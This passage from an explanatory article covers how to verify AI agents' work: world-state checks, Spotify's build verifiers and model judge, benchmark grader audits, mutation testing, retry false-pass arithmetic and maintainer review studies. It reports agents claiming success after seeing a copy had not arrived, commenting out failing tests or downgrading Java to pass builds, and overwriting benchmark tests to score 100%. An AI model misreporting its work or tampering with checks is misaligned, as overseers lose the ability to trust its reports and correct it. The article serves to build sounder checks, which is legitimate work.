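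In 20 of the 21 false reports, the agent had looked at the state before claiming success. Six times it saw that nothing had arrived and reported completion anyway. Five times it assumed the file had arrived because the transfer job had been submitted successfully, although the target still held zero bytes. Four times it mistook the total size of the parent directory for the size of the file. In the other five cases the copy did arrive, but after the deadline (the paper's separate analysis of deadlines counts four late arrivals).

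Telling these agents to verify their work would have changed little, because they mostly did, but they checked the wrong number, checked at the wrong time, or ignored what they found. An automated check avoids those mistakes if somebody decides in advance which value to read, where to read it and how long to keep reading it.

In the deletion task, a single reading would have accepted nine of the 16 failures, even though it checked the actual service rather than the agent's report. These nine readings presumably came too late or covered only part of the condition, since a reading that showed the whole condition satisfied before the deadline would normally have counted as a success under the final rule too.

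The model judge, Claude Sonnet 5, accepted no failed run in either task, but it also accepted none of the 40 successful deletions. A loop that relied on it would have kept redoing finished work. The format of the judge's answers may partly explain this, because 44 of its 56 deletion verdicts were "not determined", a category that includes answers the program could not parse.

Orzechowski and colleagues then made the separate program's verdict binding in new runs. All 56 copying runs under normal conditions ended in a verified copy, 29 of them only after a failed first attempt. In another 56 runs, the team delayed the transfer by 35 seconds so that no first attempt could meet the deadline. Of these, 53 recovered and three ended as "unverified". Later readings did not contradict any of the 109 completions the program had accepted. The evidence covers only one storage service. The copying check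 also counted bytes without comparing contents, so it would accept a corrupted file of the right length.

### A world-state check, step by step

Suppose a supplier delivers late, and the shop has to email 180 customers a new delivery date. An agent loop will write and send the emails. The shop can check the result in six steps.

1. Write the success condition before the run. Somebody other than the agent should do this, and the condition should name the exact record to read, the value it must have and the deadline. Here, by noon, the email provider's log must show exactly one delivered message for each order on the list, with the delivery date from the orders database, and no message to anybody else. "Tell customers about the delay" would leave the agent to decide what counts. The agent can see the condition as well. When Orzechowski and colleagues gave agents the condition, the deadline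 and an instruction to keep checking, failed copies fell from 23 to 8 of 56. The agents still reported six of those eight as complete.

2. Record the starting state. The log shows that a colleague wrote to 14 of the customers on Friday, so 166 remain. Without this record, the check would credit the agent with 14 messages it never sent, or the agent might write to those customers a second time.

3. Read the result back by a different path. The agent sends each message through the provider's sending interface, which replies "accepted". That reply only means that the message has joined a queue, much like the submitted transfer jobs at Onedata. The check should use a separate account that can read the delivery log but cannot send anything. The log may not show what the message looks like, so the shop also adds a test address of its own to the list of permitted recipients. A script opens the copy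 that arrives there and compares the date with the database.

4. Allow for delayed effects. Some mail servers postpone a message and accept it an hour later, and others return it after first accepting it. The check therefore reads the log every few minutes until noon. If it cannot reach the log, the verdict is "not determined", which must never count as success. A message that arrives at two o'clock is good news for the customer, but the record should still show that the run missed its deadline.

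5. Count "no change" as failure. If the log shows no new deliveries at noon, the run has failed, however busy the transcript looks. The starting record takes care of the innocent exception: if all 180 customers had already received the email, the loop should stop before the agent starts and report that there was nothing to do. The rule applies to the state that the run was supposed to change. It would be wrong to fail this run because the shop received as many complaints on Monday as on Friday.

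6. Keep the agent's claim as data only. The agent writes that it has notified all 166 customers. At noon the log shows 151 deliveries, nine returned messages and six still waiting. The loop stores the claim beside these figures but does not use it for the verdict. Over many runs, the stored claims show how often the agent's "done" is false, and a sudden rise may mean that a tool has started to return misleading replies.

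The loop must now handle the 15 undelivered messages without resending the other 151. Orzechowski and colleagues' system handles a similar problem by restarting the agent if it never issued a valid operation, and waiting if the operation was valid but the service is slow. Repeating an action needlessly is worse with email than with files, because nobody can take back a second email, while a second copy of a file does little harm. So the shop's loop should wait for the six, pass the nine bad addresses to a person, and resend only where the log shows that no message ever left.

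### Spotify's build checks and model judge

Spotify's coding agent, Honk, makes changes across thousands of software components. Many of these changes are maintenance, such as replacing an outdated library. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents*, a series of engineering posts, ranks the ways a run can fail. A run that produces no pull request is a minor annoyance. The most serious failure is a pull request that passes every automatic test but does the wrong thing, because reviewers find such changes hard to spot among thousands of others.

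The first layer of checks consists of verifiers, programs that format, build and test the code. The system chooses them based on the files in a component. For example, a pom.xml file activates the verifier for the Java build tool Maven. The system tells the agent only that it has a tool for verifying its work. The tool returns either the most relevant errors or a very short success message. The agent can use it at any time, but it can't skip the check, because the system runs every relevant verifier before opening a pull request. If any verifier fails, the system doesn't open the request.

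A passing build does not show that the agent did only what the user asked. According to InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026), a report on a talk by two Spotify engineers, agents commented out failing tests or switched to an older version of Java to make a build pass. Spotify therefore added a model judge, which compared the diff with the original prompt after the verifiers had finished. This is a good use of a judge, because a deleted test or an unrequested rewrite is visible in the diff. The judge vetoed about a quarter of several thousand sessions, and the agent corrected its work in half of those. Spotify had not evaluated the judge at the time, so the veto rate measures how often the judge objected, but not how often it was right or how many bad changes it let through.

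Spotify has since removed the judge. InfoQ reports that the judge was too rigid and blocked valid changes, and that verification steps in the prompt became enough as models improved. In an interview for Anthropic's *Office Hours*, Spotify's chief architect, Niklas Gustavsson, mentions only better models and better software around them as reasons for the removal. He recalls that the judge originally raised the success rate of pull requests from roughly 20–30% to 80%.

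That gain is hard to reconcile with the published veto rate. Suppose 30 of 100 sessions would produce a good pull request without a judge. The judge vetoes 25 bad ones, and the agent fixes half of those. About 42 of the 87 pull requests that remain are then good, or just under half. Either the two figures describe different periods, or the 80% includes other improvements Spotify made at the same time.

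Spotify kept the builds, and Honk now sends its changes to a separate service that runs them through the company's normal build system and opens a pull request only after everything passes. This also lets Honk test iPhone apps, which need a Mac. *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports that Spotify has merged more than 2.5 million automated maintenance changes so far, the vast majority with no human in the loop. Fixed scripts produced many of these before Honk existed. Gustavsson says that teams could once neglect their automated tests because they could look at every change themselves, and that Spotify had to build much better tests before it could merge changes without that review.

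### How much the checking step contributes

Dastidar tried to separate the effect of Leni's verification loop from the rest of the product. On the 400 spreadsheet tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 alone scored 80.25%, and Leni's system, using the same model, scored 91.25%. Better prompts and the program around the model accounted for 9.5 of those 11 points. The verification loop added the other 1.5 points by repairing six workbooks.

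The 9.5 points are a rough estimate because the 80.25% comes from a public leaderboard, where the model had only a three-line prompt. The 1.5 points are more reliable because they come from counting repairs within a single run. Dastidar's advice to treat differences of less than about three points as unresolved applies to comparisons between runs.

This contribution may have been limited by the small model that compares the recalculated values with the task, rather than by the world state as evidence. The model raised no false alarms on the 357 correct workbooks it examined, but it missed most of the errors. Dastidar estimates that catching more errors could add up to eight points, whereas repairing more of the flagged ones could add at most half a point. Fixed rules might catch many of the missed errors, but Dastidar had not yet gone through them to find out why the model missed them. Still,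 where the expected value is known in advance, comparing it with the result in code is safer than asking a model whether the result looks right.

### Costs, and goals with no quick measure

A world-state check can take few resources to run. For the two models whose bills Orzechowski and colleagues could track, making the verdict binding raised spending on the model by 5% to 17%, including the extra attempts. Watching 100 tasks at once took about a third of one processor core. Building the check takes more work, because somebody has to find the right record, arrange read-only access and keep the connection working. Park and Choi point out that this work doesn't transfer between services, since each has its own signs of progress. They advise against building such a check for short, one-off jobs and for tasks whose completion is visible in the transcript.

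A more serious objection is that many goals have no outside measure that responds during the run. Park and Choi's simulator reacted at once and without noise, but real customers respond slowly and unpredictably. Suppose the shop gets about 100 new sign-ups a week and a better page would bring 105. Chance moves the difference between two weeks by about 14 in either direction, so a rule that accepts only increases would reject this real improvement more than a third of the time. It would also accept nearly half of the changes that do nothing. Park and Choi suggest using a statistical interval to decide whether to accept a change, but with numbers this small the shop would need months of data for each one.

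The shop can partly avoid this problem by using two measures. The loop checks something quick, such as whether the new page is live and a test customer can sign up, and a person reviews sign-ups once a month. The monthly review is needed because the quick check shows only that the agent did the work, not whether the work was worth doing. Treating a passed quick check as proof that the work was worthwhile would be a milder form of the mistake in the 61-cycle loop.

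A strict outside measure can also block useful work. An evaluator that requires more sign-ups will reject every code clean-up, because clean-ups leave sign-ups unchanged. Park and Choi's remedy is to apply the strict rule only after the measure has been flat for a set number of days.

The measure can also be too narrow. In the experiment, the agent once removed the step in which new users confirm their email address. The simulator counted seven more sign-ups, but the model judge rejected the change because it would let in unverified users. The experiment's scoring counted this rejection as an error, though many website owners would agree with it. A loop could use the outside measure to check whether the number rose and a judge to look for ways of raising it that nobody wants.

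Some questions can't be checked against an outside measurement. Dastidar's system also handles questions built on invented facts, such as a request to apply a method that does not exist. A small model splits the question into claims and must accept or reject each one before the main model answers. On a benchmark of 100 such questions, the share that the system correctly rejected rose from 87% to 97% with Claude Opus 4.6. In a separate test, it did not refuse any of 100 legitimate expert questions. The result is encouraging, but a panel of model judges scored the benchmark, and the method can only detect inventions that the small model has some way to recognize.

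When no automatic check is available, people have to check the work. A later post in Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes how Honk moved data pipelines (programs that process data on a schedule) from two old datasets to their replacements. The pipelines' code rarely came with tests that could run during a build, so Honk could not verify its own changes. Spotify rolled out 240 of Honk's pull requests and relied on the teams that owned the pipelines to test the changes by hand before merging.

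## Testing an automated check before relying on it

A check that reads the right record can still contain a mistake. Suppose the shop's developer writes a script that searches the sales records for orders with a doubled discount, but misspells a column name. The script finds no such orders whether or not the repair worked, so every attempt passes. Running the script on the records from before the repair would have exposed the mistake, because it should have found some doubled discounts there.

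### Trial runs with known answers

The simplest way to test a check is to run it on work of known quality and require the right verdict each time. Suppose the discount check places a test order for €50 with a code worth €5, goes back from the payment page, tries again and reads the total. The total should be €45, but the fault makes it €40. The developer could try the check on six cases.

| What the check runs on | Required verdict | What a wrong verdict would suggest |
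|---|---|---|
| The shop's code before any repair | Fail | The check cannot detect the fault |
| A full run of the loop with an agent that exits at once | Fail | Something other than the agent's work produces the pass |
| The developer's own repair | Pass | The check or its test environment is broken |
| A second correct repair, written differently | Pass | The check accepts only one way of writing the repair |
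| A repair that works only until the customer goes back twice | Fail | The check covers too few cases |
| A "repair" that removes the discount, so the total is €50 | Fail | The check looks for the wrong total but not for the right one |

The do-nothing run tests the whole loop, including the setup before the agent starts and the report at the end, whereas running the check on the untouched code tests only the script. Beni's software would have failed the do-nothing run because it counted any run that ended without an error as complete.

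In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to test the official graders of several agent benchmarks. Where a task came with a step-by-step reference solution, the grader had to pass that solution and fail a run that did nothing. The team also created near-misses by removing one step or slightly changing one value, and harmless variants by adding steps such as an extra lookup. Whenever a verdict differed from the expected one, a person decided whether the grader or the trial case was wrong.

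The near-misses exposed faults that the do-nothing run missed. On 33 of 146 airline and banking tasks from tau2-bench, the grader failed the do-nothing run but passed at least one near-miss. On those 33 tasks, the grader caught an average of 53% of the near-misses, so an agent that skipped a required step had roughly an even chance of passing. On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark with hand-written tests, the tests for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to a reference solution with one block of changes missing.

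Model judges need the same trials, and each trial should be repeated. The benchmark MCP-Atlas uses one judge for all 500 tasks. With the judge's randomness setting at zero, Zhang and colleagues gave it identical input twice, and its verdict changed on 72 tasks. The judge's instructions allow numbers to be up to 5% off, but it failed numbers that were 4% off on 100 tasks and passed numbers that were 6% off on 40.

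### A do-nothing agent on tau-bench

The do-nothing run is worth doing even though it may seem obvious, because a widely used benchmark failed it. Tau-bench, from the AI company Sierra, is the predecessor of tau2-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Advani used, and it also grades agents on the final database. Some requests break the rules, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse them. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing can pass these tasks too.

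Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that such tasks made up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the retail set. As a result, an agent that returned empty responses and couldn't look up a ticket or interpret a rule scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

Sierra has since repaired other parts of the benchmark. For tau2-bench, it audited the simulators in every domain and corrected faults such as conversations that ended too early. Its *τ-Bench* documentation lists more than 75 task fixes for the next version, tau3-bench. These repairs do not seem to have removed the tasks on which an agent gets full marks for doing nothing. Zhang and colleagues still found 23 of them in the airline domain. Their audit included banking tasks, which Sierra introduced with tau3-bench, so it is recent enough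 to reflect that version.

This also affects Advani's figures. Advani looked for false successes only among the tau2-bench runs that the grader failed, so the count omits any runs that the grader wrongly passed.

A grader can distinguish a correct refusal from an idle run if it also requires evidence that the agent did the work, such as a record that it looked up the ticket and told the customer which rule applied. The shop has the same problem with mistaken bug reports. When the agent rightly changes nothing, the check should still require a log showing that the agent tried and failed to reproduce the bug.

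### Mutation testing

Mutation testing systematically produces deliberately broken work. A program makes one small change to correct code, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and runs the tests. The altered version, called a mutant, is caught if at least one test fails and survives if they all pass. The share of mutants caught estimates the tests' catch rate for faults of that kind.

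In the shop, the repaired code might apply a discount only if the order doesn't already have one. The check catches a mutant that deletes this condition, because the total falls to €40, and another that changes the discount from €5 to €6, because the total falls to €44. A third mutant marks the discount code as used for everyone after the first order. It survives because the check places only one order, but the developer can catch it by adding an order from a second test customer.

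A mutant that passes the tests doesn't always reveal a gap in them, because some changes do no harm. Zhang and colleagues made 133 altered versions of correct solutions to tasks in the benchmark Terminal-Bench, by cutting the reference script short or corrupting an output file. Of these, 44 passed the official tests. But 15 of the 44 had the same effect as the original, another 19 still met every requirement of the task, and only ten were wrong. If all 89 rejected versions were also wrong, the tests caught about 90% of the wrong versions. Counting all 44 as misses would have put the figure at 67%.

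The developer can also delete one of the check's conditions and repeat the trials. If every verdict stays the same, the condition may be redundant, or the trials may not include a case that tests it. Suppose the discount check also confirms that the customer is charged only once. Deleting that condition will change no verdicts unless one of the trial repairs charges the customer twice.

A catch rate measured on mutants may not hold for an agent's real mistakes, which can be larger and stranger than a changed comparison sign. So when someone finds a false pass in normal use, the developer should add that work to the trials.

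### Checks that pass without checking anything

Some checks have no way to fail, or lose it when something around them changes. Four causes are common.

- No tests run. A developer moves the discount tests to a folder that the test command does not search. No test fails because there are none to fail, and some test programs report that as success. The loop should require a minimum number of completed tests and stop if the number drops unexpectedly.

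- Something hides an error. The script cannot connect to the sales database, and code meant to keep the loop from crashing returns an empty list instead. An empty list of doubled discounts looks just like a repaired shop. As with the email log, the verdict should then be "not determined".

- The program never reaches the test. The check compares the total with €45 only if the order has a discount, so a repair that removes all discounts skips the comparison. Zhang and colleagues found a related fault in a grader for a survival analysis. It searched the analysis script for five text patterns, all of which could appear in a line that never ran. It passed a solution that had replaced the survival times with random numbers.

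- The check reads old output. The agent's run writes no new report, and the check compares last night's report with a saved copy of itself. Zhu and colleagues describe a related fault in KernelBench, a benchmark for graphics-card programs, which left the correct answers in the card's memory. A program could read them there without calculating anything. Deleting old output before each run prevents this.

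An agent can also disable a working check. SWE-Lancer, another programming benchmark, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite them without the password. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% without solving any task by substituting tests that only check that one equals one. The loop should run its tests from a copy that the agent can't change.

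The developer who ran the 160 browser tests made a mistake of this kind in the analysis. The developer suspected that in every false success on the login task, the agent had already logged in before its last step. A script reported that this pattern held in 100% of cases. But it looked for the pattern only in the code that handled false successes and never labelled a successful run, so it would have printed 100% whether or not the suspicion was right. A new version labelled every run and confirmed the suspicion, finding the pattern in 17 of 17 false successes. It also found the pattern in none of 36 successes, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because a successful run ends with the action that logs the agent in.

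### Graders written by a model

Writing and testing a check for every task takes time, so Zhang and colleagues also built Veritas, a system that writes graders. It is a coding agent supplied with a list of the evidence the grader can read, a library of rules from fields such as banking and law, and nine principles for writing graders. It has access to the task and the starting state but not the reference solution.

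After writing a grader, Veritas runs a simple test on it. If the grader crashes, or passes work known to be wrong, such as the untouched starting state, the agent gets one chance to rewrite the grader. The test varies by benchmark, and on tau2-bench it only checks that the grader file exists and loads.

A good generated grader can reject a placeholder solution that a weaker one passes. In one task, an agent had to write a program that locates damage on a plate from ultrasonic signals, and the starting files included a placeholder that always answered with the centre of the plate. A plain coding agent wrote a grader that checked only whether the answer was a valid point on the plate, so the placeholder passed. Veritas's grader simulated damage at three chosen points and required each answer to be within 3 centimetres of the damage, and the placeholder failed at the first point.

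Zhang and colleagues compare generated graders with official ones using Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of verdicts that agree, and *p*ₑ is the share that would agree by chance. If two-thirds of the work is bad, a grader that fails everything will agree with the official verdict two-thirds of the time, but its kappa is zero. The team also counts a missing verdict as wrong.

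On tau2-bench, Veritas scored 0.787, and the best of seven plain coding agents using the same model scored 0.726. That lead of 0.061 is smaller than the 0.083 difference between two identical runs of that agent. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's graders rejected the do-nothing run on 97% of tasks but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, a problem that testing with the do-nothing run alone would not have revealed.

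The team tried to improve Veritas over 32 rounds, proposing one edit per round, and kept four. An automatic filter first blocked edits that named a particular task or borrowed from a reference solution. The edited system then had to agree better with the official graders on a separate set of validation tasks, and the standard became stricter over time. In the first 11 rounds, an edit needed only an average gain with no benchmark getting worse, and two passed. In rounds 12 to 25, a gain on a single benchmark was enough, but it had to exceed normal variation and hold up in a second run. Two edits passed, each because of a gain on one benchmark outside the main results. The last seven rounds required a statistical test followed by a confirmation run, and no edit passed.

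One of the edits that failed in the last seven rounds would have tested each new grader on synthetic wrong answers. Its failure is weak evidence against the idea, because the validation sets included only 19 tasks from tau2-bench and 42 from SWE-bench Verified, and results varied so much between runs that a modest improvement would have been hard to distinguish from luck. Luck could also partly explain the two edits accepted under the loosest rule.

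### Checks that reject good work

Official graders can also be too strict. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real projects, each with tests from the original fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, but it is at least 16% (82 of 500).

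In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the code that the task had left open. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the problem description, so a correct repair that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description did not include. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

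Such tests can reward a model for remembering the original repair. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which was not in the task description. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the Django web framework had added the parameter in about version 4.1.

OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark it had recommended. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. Investigator agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. The closer review covered only flagged tasks, so it could have missed other broken tasks.

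Some tests in SWE-bench Pro were too lenient and others too strict. For 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests covered too little, so incomplete work could pass. The agents and researcher put the share of tasks with this fault at 4.1%. Making a check stricter for every task would therefore correct some errors and worsen others.

In the shop example, the developer can find out whether a test is too strict by running it on a second correct repair that is written differently. The test should require a total of €45, not a function with a particular name. The developer also needs to repeat these trials now and then, because a check can become too strict without anyone editing it. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to live websites had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks in the benchmark OSWorld, which lowered one leading agent's score on the 46 tasks by 28 percentage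 points.

### What retries do to the false-pass rate

A loop that retries until something passes gives its check many chances to make a mistake. Suppose a check passes 10% of bad work, and an agent makes ten independent attempts at a task that it cannot solve. The chance that the check rejects all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The chance that the loop accepts a wrong result is therefore

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

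If a check passes bad work at a rate of *f*, the chance that it passes at least one of *n* independent bad attempts is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To keep that chance below 5% over ten attempts, the check can pass only about 0.5% of bad work.

Allowing more attempts can greatly increase the share of wrong results accepted across a batch. Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks at the first attempt and cannot solve the other 20, and the check always passes good work. If the agent gets one attempt at each of those 20 tasks, the loop will accept about 82 results, of which about two are wrong. With ten attempts at each, it will accept about 93, of which about 13 (14%) are wrong.

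These figures change if the attempts are not independent. Suppose the check passes 10% of bad attempts because it has no test for one kind of task, which makes up a tenth of all tasks. It then passes all bad work on those tasks and none on the rest, so the chance that bad work gets through stays at 10% however often the agent tries. If the check instead passes 20% of bad attempts on half of the tasks and none on the other half, the average is still 10%, but the chance after ten attempts is about 45%.

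Dependence between attempts can also make a false pass more likely. A loop usually returns the error message to the agent, which may then learn what the check accepts without learning how to solve the task. If the false-pass rate starts at 10% and rises by five percentage points with each attempt, the chance of accepting a wrong result within ten attempts is about 98%. With a judge as inconsistent as the one in MCP-Atlas, an agent might get bad work accepted by resubmitting it unchanged.

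The loop can limit the damage by capping the number of attempts and recording how many each result needed. It can also run a second check, once, on the accepted result. If that check passes 10% of bad work, independently of the first check, the 65% falls to about 6.5%. A result that fails the second check must end the run or go to a person, because more retries would give the second check many chances to pass bad work too.

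Retries help when a check rejects good work at random, since the agent can submit it again. But if a test rejects good work every time because it doesn't use the name `get_annotation`, the agent will either use up its attempts or, as in Dastidar's formula, damage work that was already correct.

### When the agent writes its own tests

An agent has even more influence over a check if it writes the tests. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave models a weak program for playing an Atari game and some tests for it. The model could rewrite both in each of ten rounds. The team then scored the final program in 30 games whose results the model never saw. These games had altered conditions, such as a chance that the game would repeat the previous action.

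Seven models and five games made 35 combinations. Every final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests, but 15 scored below random play in the hidden games. Six of those were in Pong, where the programs lost every point and scored the minimum of −21, hardly worse than the −20.7 of random play. In Seaquest, GPT-5.5's program scored zero despite passing all of the model's own tests.

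Guo and colleagues used the game Breakout to compare five rules for accepting a new version, along with a variant of the fifth. The figures below are averages for the five models that finished under every rule, with three runs each. Random play scores 1.7, and the human reference score is 30.5.

| Rule for accepting a new version | Average hidden score |
|---|---|
| Accept every version | 9.8 |
| Allow changes to the tests only if they make them stricter | 6.4 |
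| Require the new version to beat a trivial program | 5.8 |
| Let the agent's own tests decide, and keep the old version if they fail | 9.6 |
| Let a hidden outside test decide, and tell the agent only the verdict | 21.6 |
| Use the same outside test, but show the agent its scores | 15.0 |

The fifth rule is the team's own method, SEAL. Its outside test plays the old and new versions on hidden games, separate from those used for the final measurement, and rejects a new version that does clearly worse. Stricter tests did not help on average, probably because an agent can write demanding tests for situations that rarely arise in the real game. Showing the agent the scores also lowered the average, which is a reason to return only a verdict when the agent doesn't need more detail.

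The table probably overstates the value of the outside test, because the agent did not get the same number of tries under every rule. In a smaller trial with four models and equal numbers of candidate versions, accepting every candidate scored 7.7, using the agent's own tests with the old version as a fallback scored 13.9, and SEAL scored 15.4. Most of the gain in that trial came from being able to keep an earlier version.

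The outside test is sometimes wrong too. In one run, it accepted a version that raised the test score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the score in the final hidden games from 17.6 to 13.8.

Guo and colleagues also derive a limit on any check that relies only on evidence available to the agent. Let *α* be the share of acceptable versions that the check rejects, and *β* the share of worse versions that it accepts. Let *d* measure how differently the evidence is distributed for the two groups, from 0 if it looks the same to 1 if it separates them completely. Then

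*α* + *β* ≥ 1 − *d*

If *d* is 0.3, a check that rejects 10% of acceptable versions will accept at least 60% of worse ones. Analyzing the same evidence more carefully cannot lower this limit. New evidence helps only if it makes acceptable and worse versions easier to tell apart.

### A limit on automatic gates

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic gate can be right about every possible update to an agent. They treat an agent as a program and an update as a new program. The gate must always finish and either accept or reject the update. A perfect gate would accept every real improvement and reject every other update.

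The proof assumes that whether an update is an improvement depends on what the program does with no time limit, and that the new program may contain a copy of the gate. Suppose a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1, and the current program scores 0. Now suppose an update runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. If the gate accepts the update, it has accepted a program that is no improvement. If it rejects the update, it has rejected a real improvement. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program can exist.

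The same difficulty applies to a gate that only has to find one improvement among many proposals, and to a gate that makes random choices with a limited error rate. Keeping the gate secret makes it harder to write an update that defeats it, but the gate would still misjudge that update. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics is old and that the basic result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953. It is also a worst-case result, which shows that for any given gate some update will defeat it, but not that ordinary updates will.

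The proof does not apply to a loop that limits how long each program may run and how many proposals it considers. The gate can then run every proposal up to the time limit and compare the scores. The self-referring update no longer works, because it would have to run the whole gate before producing its own answer. That takes longer than the time limit, so the update scores 0. Most practical loops already have such limits.

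The guarantee then covers only the score within the time limit. Suppose an agent can solve 20 tasks, but all of them too slowly to count. Each update makes one task fast enough and breaks another, so the measured score rises by one and the gate correctly registers an improvement in that score. After ten updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 10, but the agent can solve only 10 tasks even without a time limit, down from 20. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would expose the loss.

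The theorem does not apply to a gate that includes a person's judgment, because a person is not a program guaranteed to finish with an answer. It therefore does not establish how much a human reviewer would catch.

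## Reviewing work that has already passed automated grading

Checking all eleven of the shop's pull requests by hand would take the developer almost two hours, and all have already passed the tests. The review is worthwhile only if a person notices faults that the tests don't cover. The best measurement of how often people find such faults comes from open-source maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project.

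### What maintainers reject after the tests have passed

In March 2026, METR, a research organization that measures what AI models can do, published a study of agents' repairs that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. METR wanted to know how many the projects would accept. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests by AI agents. Two of them work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The pull requests came from five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems.

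The maintainers worked in GitHub, as they would for a real contribution, and either accepted each change or requested revisions. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written the change, though they may sometimes have guessed. Hiding the author matters because reviewers treat AI code differently. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey about changes that had passed all automatic checks. For code clean-ups that should not alter a program's behaviour, 146 respondents were less willing to accept the change without an explanation if an AI had written it, and 21 were more willing.

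After METR adjusted for inconsistency in the reviews, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the grader's pass rate. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the grader passed about 58% of all attempts and that the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. The maintainers therefore rejected about 60% of the patches that had passed, or about 40% after adjustment. METR describes that share as roughly half.

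The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not fix the reported problem, some fixed it but broke other code, and some worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on code quality, so the benchmark score rose while the acceptance rate barely changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, and GPT-5 was weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

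Objections to style do not explain the whole gap. METR also asked the maintainers how close each patch was to an acceptable change. When it counted every patch rated above 80% as a success, the agents still scored only about half as high as they had under the automated grader.

### How consistent the reviewers were

The adjustment comes from 47 patches written by people, all of which the projects had merged in the past. METR mixed them in with the agents' work, and the maintainers accepted only about 68% of them. If a model's raw acceptance rate is 34%, METR divides it by this baseline:

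0.34 / 0.68 = 0.50

The model therefore scores 50%, meaning the maintainers accepted its work half as often as they accepted human work that had already been merged.

The division assumes that reviewers never accept a bad patch. Let *q* be the share of patches that deserve to be merged, *a* the share of deserving patches that reviewers accept, and *b* the share of undeserving patches that they accept. The raw acceptance rate *m* is then

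*m* = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*

With *a* = 0.68 and *b* = 0, a raw rate of 34% gives *q* = 0.50. If the reviewers accept 10% of the undeserving patches, *q* falls to (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or about 41%. The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its true value could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted score between about 43% and 63%. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

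The maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches, all of which the same projects had once merged. Yet they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to an acceptable change on average, and put about 85% of them at 80% or more. They mostly agreed that the work was nearly finished, and the noise was in deciding whether it was finished enough. Some of the disagreement may also reflect project standards that have changed since the original merge.

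For the shop, this means one reviewer's objection to the style of a fix is weak evidence that the grader made a mistake. An objection that the shop still applies the discount twice is stronger evidence, because anyone can check this by placing an order.

### Limits of the study, and newer work

Each agent had one attempt at each problem and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas a human contributor would normally revise and resubmit the patch. METR therefore does not claim that the agents were unable to satisfy a maintainer, and suggests that better instructions might fix many of the quality problems.

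The maintainers also had no automated tests to run, because METR had restored each project to an old version whose test service no longer worked. METR told them that the patches had passed a test-based grader and asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. It also assumed that the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the grader. When it showed them 31 of the failed patches, covering 27 problems, they found a valid repair for only one problem. But METR did not choose those patches at random, and OpenAI's audit suggests that the benchmark's tests reject good work more often than that.

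The study covers one benchmark and three projects, and the adjusted gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. It includes no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is about a year old. Across the five models, the acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's pass rate. Without GPT-5, that difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, so the trend is too uncertain to extend to current models.

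The closest later work is a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that open-source maintainers built from their own projects, spending more than 40 hours on each. The maintainers also specified which problems would stop them from merging a solution, and a solution with any of these problems scores zero. In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

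These results suggest that much newer models still had difficulty meeting maintainers' standards. They do not repeat METR's measurement, however, because tests and model judges, rather than maintainers, check each patch against the maintainers' conditions. The benchmark also comes from a company that sells a coding agent.

### Other results that changed on inspection

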